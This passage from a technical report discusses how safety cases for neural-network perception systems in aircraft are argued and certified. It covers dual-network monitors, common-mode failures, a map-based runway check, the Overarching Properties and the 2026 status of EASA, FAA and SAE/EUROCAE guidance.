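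Treating the proved monitor as channel B would understate the system's failure rate. Suppose the two networks make the same mistake on 0.1% of signs, as in the earlier invented figures, and each is wrong on 2%. If the proof left only a 0.1% chance of a fault in the monitor, multiplying 2% by 0.1% would give a failure rate of 2 in 100,000. But the networks would agree on a wrong answer for 100 in 100,000 signs, which is 50 times as many.

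The calculation is wrong because the proof covers only the comparison. Channel B has to make the aircraft safe when channel A fails, but the monitor cannot do this when both networks make the same mistake. The monitor is certainly imperfect for the task of warning the pilot about every holding-position sign, so q is 1 and the bound is no better than channel A's own failure rate.

| Candidate for channel B | Can it act when both networks are wrong? | Could it be perfect? |
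|---|---|---|
| Second neural network | No, if it shares the mistake | No |
| Proved comparing monitor | No | Only at comparing outputs |
| Colour check on "information" signs | Sometimes | No, because some light will mislead it |
| Airport map and satellite position | Yes | Possibly, if the map and position are sound |

A map-based check is the most promising option. It would store the holding positions at each airport, use satellite positioning to measure the distance to the nearest one, and order a stop if the aircraft came too close without clearance. The logic is a few lines of arithmetic, so engineers could prove it correct in much the same way as the monitor.

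The claim must cover the map. If the map misplaces one holding position in 500, channel B is certainly imperfect, even if its program has no faults. The engineers must then either verify every position on the map or estimate how often map errors coincide with network errors, which brings back the problem of joint failures. They must verify the map again after every update. They must also account separately for lost satellite signals and hardware faults, which can disable a channel even if its design is perfect. Because the check can stop an aircraft, they also need a limit on unnecessary stops, particularly in the middle of a runway.

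### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

The FAA and NASA are considering another way to structure the argument, called the Overarching Properties. It is meant for software that existing standards do not suit, and it consists of three properties:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the people who need the system want.
- **Correctness:** the system implements the defined behaviour correctly under foreseeable operating conditions.
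- **Innocuity:** any part of the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Paul and colleagues applied these properties to the hypothetical runway alignment system in their study for the FAA. For each property, they wrote an argument with a main claim and premises that each need evidence. Their approach does not prescribe specific tools or tests. It applies only to the neural network and its input filter, and engineers can continue to use DO-178C for the conventional parts. In a two-network system, DO-178C would cover the monitor and camera software.

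The premises for Intent are that the requirements are correct, complete and verifiable, and that the training data suits the foreseeable conditions and contains no wrong or malicious examples. For Correctness, engineers test the network after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. They use a dataset that the developers have not seen, so that nobody can tune the network to pass the tests.

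The study's requirements show how easily a team can fall short on Intent. The published system requirement and high-level requirement mention only the aircraft's angle to the runway, not its sideways distance from the centre line, and neither states how accurate the angle must be. A network could meet both requirements and still give a badly wrong distance or angle. Paul and colleagues wrote the requirements to illustrate a method and call one of them notional, so the flaw is in the example, not in the three properties.

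Innocuity is the hardest property to show because, as with traceability, engineers cannot point to the part of a network that the requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues instead list the ways in which the network could contribute to a hazard and match each with a requirement that reduces the danger. For example, the network could give wrong values if common disturbances are missing from the training data. The matching requirement is that the training data must include all known variations that can affect the output, apart from deliberate attacks. Some failures cannot be prevented inside the network, so the requirement applies to a component that receives its output, as with the alarm that sounds when all three perception units disagree.

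Paul and colleagues conclude that if every listed failure has such a requirement, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact. This follows only if the list is complete and the requirements work. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for a system in the real world. A requirement may also cover only part of a danger. The alarm, for example, does not sound if the units agree on a wrong position.

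For the runway sign system, the argument would treat the monitor as the component that receives the networks' outputs. A requirement on the monitor would deal with an error in one network. The list would also have to include both networks making the same mistake, which the monitor cannot deal with. The engineers would then need another measure, such as the map-based check, or evidence that the case is rare enough. The method has the advantage of forcing the team to write down a problem that a count of objectives can hide.

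The study leaves several questions open:

- How can engineers define an unusual input precisely enough to design the filter?
- How can they put a number on a network's failure probability, as they do for a conventional sensor?
- Can the arguments include some explanation of how the network works?
- How can they test whether a dataset represents a complicated operating domain?
- How can they reliably detect a network's failures during operation?

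Adding a second network and a monitor partly addresses the last question. The questions about failure probability and datasets are more serious for a two-network system, because the claim that the networks rarely agree on a wrong answer depends on the answers to both. Paul and colleagues also say that more work is needed before anyone can rigorously validate the arguments, and the study carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

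### What aviation authorities accept in late 2026

The documents that apply specifically to machine learning in aviation are still guidance, proposals and drafts.

| Body | Document | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Usable in projects, but not definitive | Systems that assist or work with people |
| EASA | Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed in August 2026 | Adds advanced automation and more AI techniques |
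| EASA | NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
| FAA | AI roadmap and issue papers | Decisions case by case | Starts with less critical functions |
| SAE and EUROCAE | ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Supervised learning up to DAL C |

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants to publish guidance before it approves many systems. In Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA describes its objectives as usable but not yet definitive or detailed. EASA can apply them to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how the applicant will meet the rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds systems that operate with a person at a distance or with nobody present, and accepted comments until August 12. In a September paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed.

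EASA is also preparing formal rules. Its notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes two EASA restrictions that matter for a two-network system. At first, EASA will not accept machine-learning parts at DAL A or B, and will accept only networks trained by supervised learning before they enter service. It also does not allow a lower assurance level for a machine-learning part simply because it belongs to a larger system.

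The second restriction could be a serious problem for the runway system, which depends on reducing two networks from DAL C to DAL D. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not discuss dissimilar networks with a monitor, and EASA might treat that case differently. A team should settle this with EASA before building the second network, because the reduction is one of the main reasons for having that network.

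EASA's newer objectives also change what the team has to prove about the architecture. Dmitriev and colleagues used the architecture to justify four objectives in their table, but found no counterpart for any of them in EASA's 2023 guidance. EASA asks for a numerical bound on how much worse a network may perform on new data. A separate bound for each network would not be enough to assess the pair, so the team would still need to test both networks on the same images.

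The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Under its issue paper process, an applicant and the agency agree in writing how a new kind of system can meet the existing rules. For example, Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, a DAL D function. The FAA approved a way to show compliance based on the network's design, training data and test results. Although the network was only one part of the software, the FAA did not relax its requirements for it.

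The FAA also expects evidence about the finished network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report hosted by the US Department of Transportation's library, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

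The standard most relevant to RSC-SM is ARP6983/ED-324, which the engineering society SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing together. In a 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the two organizations limit the first issue to networks that do not learn in service and to functions no higher than DAL C. RSC-SM is within these limits, but RSC-AU and the runway alignment system are not. The presentation gives a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. The first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments.

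The draft leaves some doubt about how to treat a measured error rate. The presentation describes an installed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also says that safety in machine learning depends on performance thresholds and accepted levels of error. The second description fits a two-network system better, since engineers know that each network will sometimes be wrong and need to show that both are rarely wrong together. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. EASA is mainly concerned that the standard may arrive too late for its own rules.

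The glossary of the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* includes GAME, a French rail principle under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Engineers could therefore compare the errors of a system that reads railway signals with those of human drivers, instead of starting from a fixed failure rate. They would still need to know how often both networks miss the same signal.

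For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken processor or a programming mistake. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. If both networks give the same wrong answer in fog, that is a SOTIF problem, because the processors, the code and the monitor may all be working correctly. In aviation, Paul and colleagues address the same problem by treating a network's wrong answer as a failure condition if it can contribute to a hazard, even when such mistakes are normal for the network.
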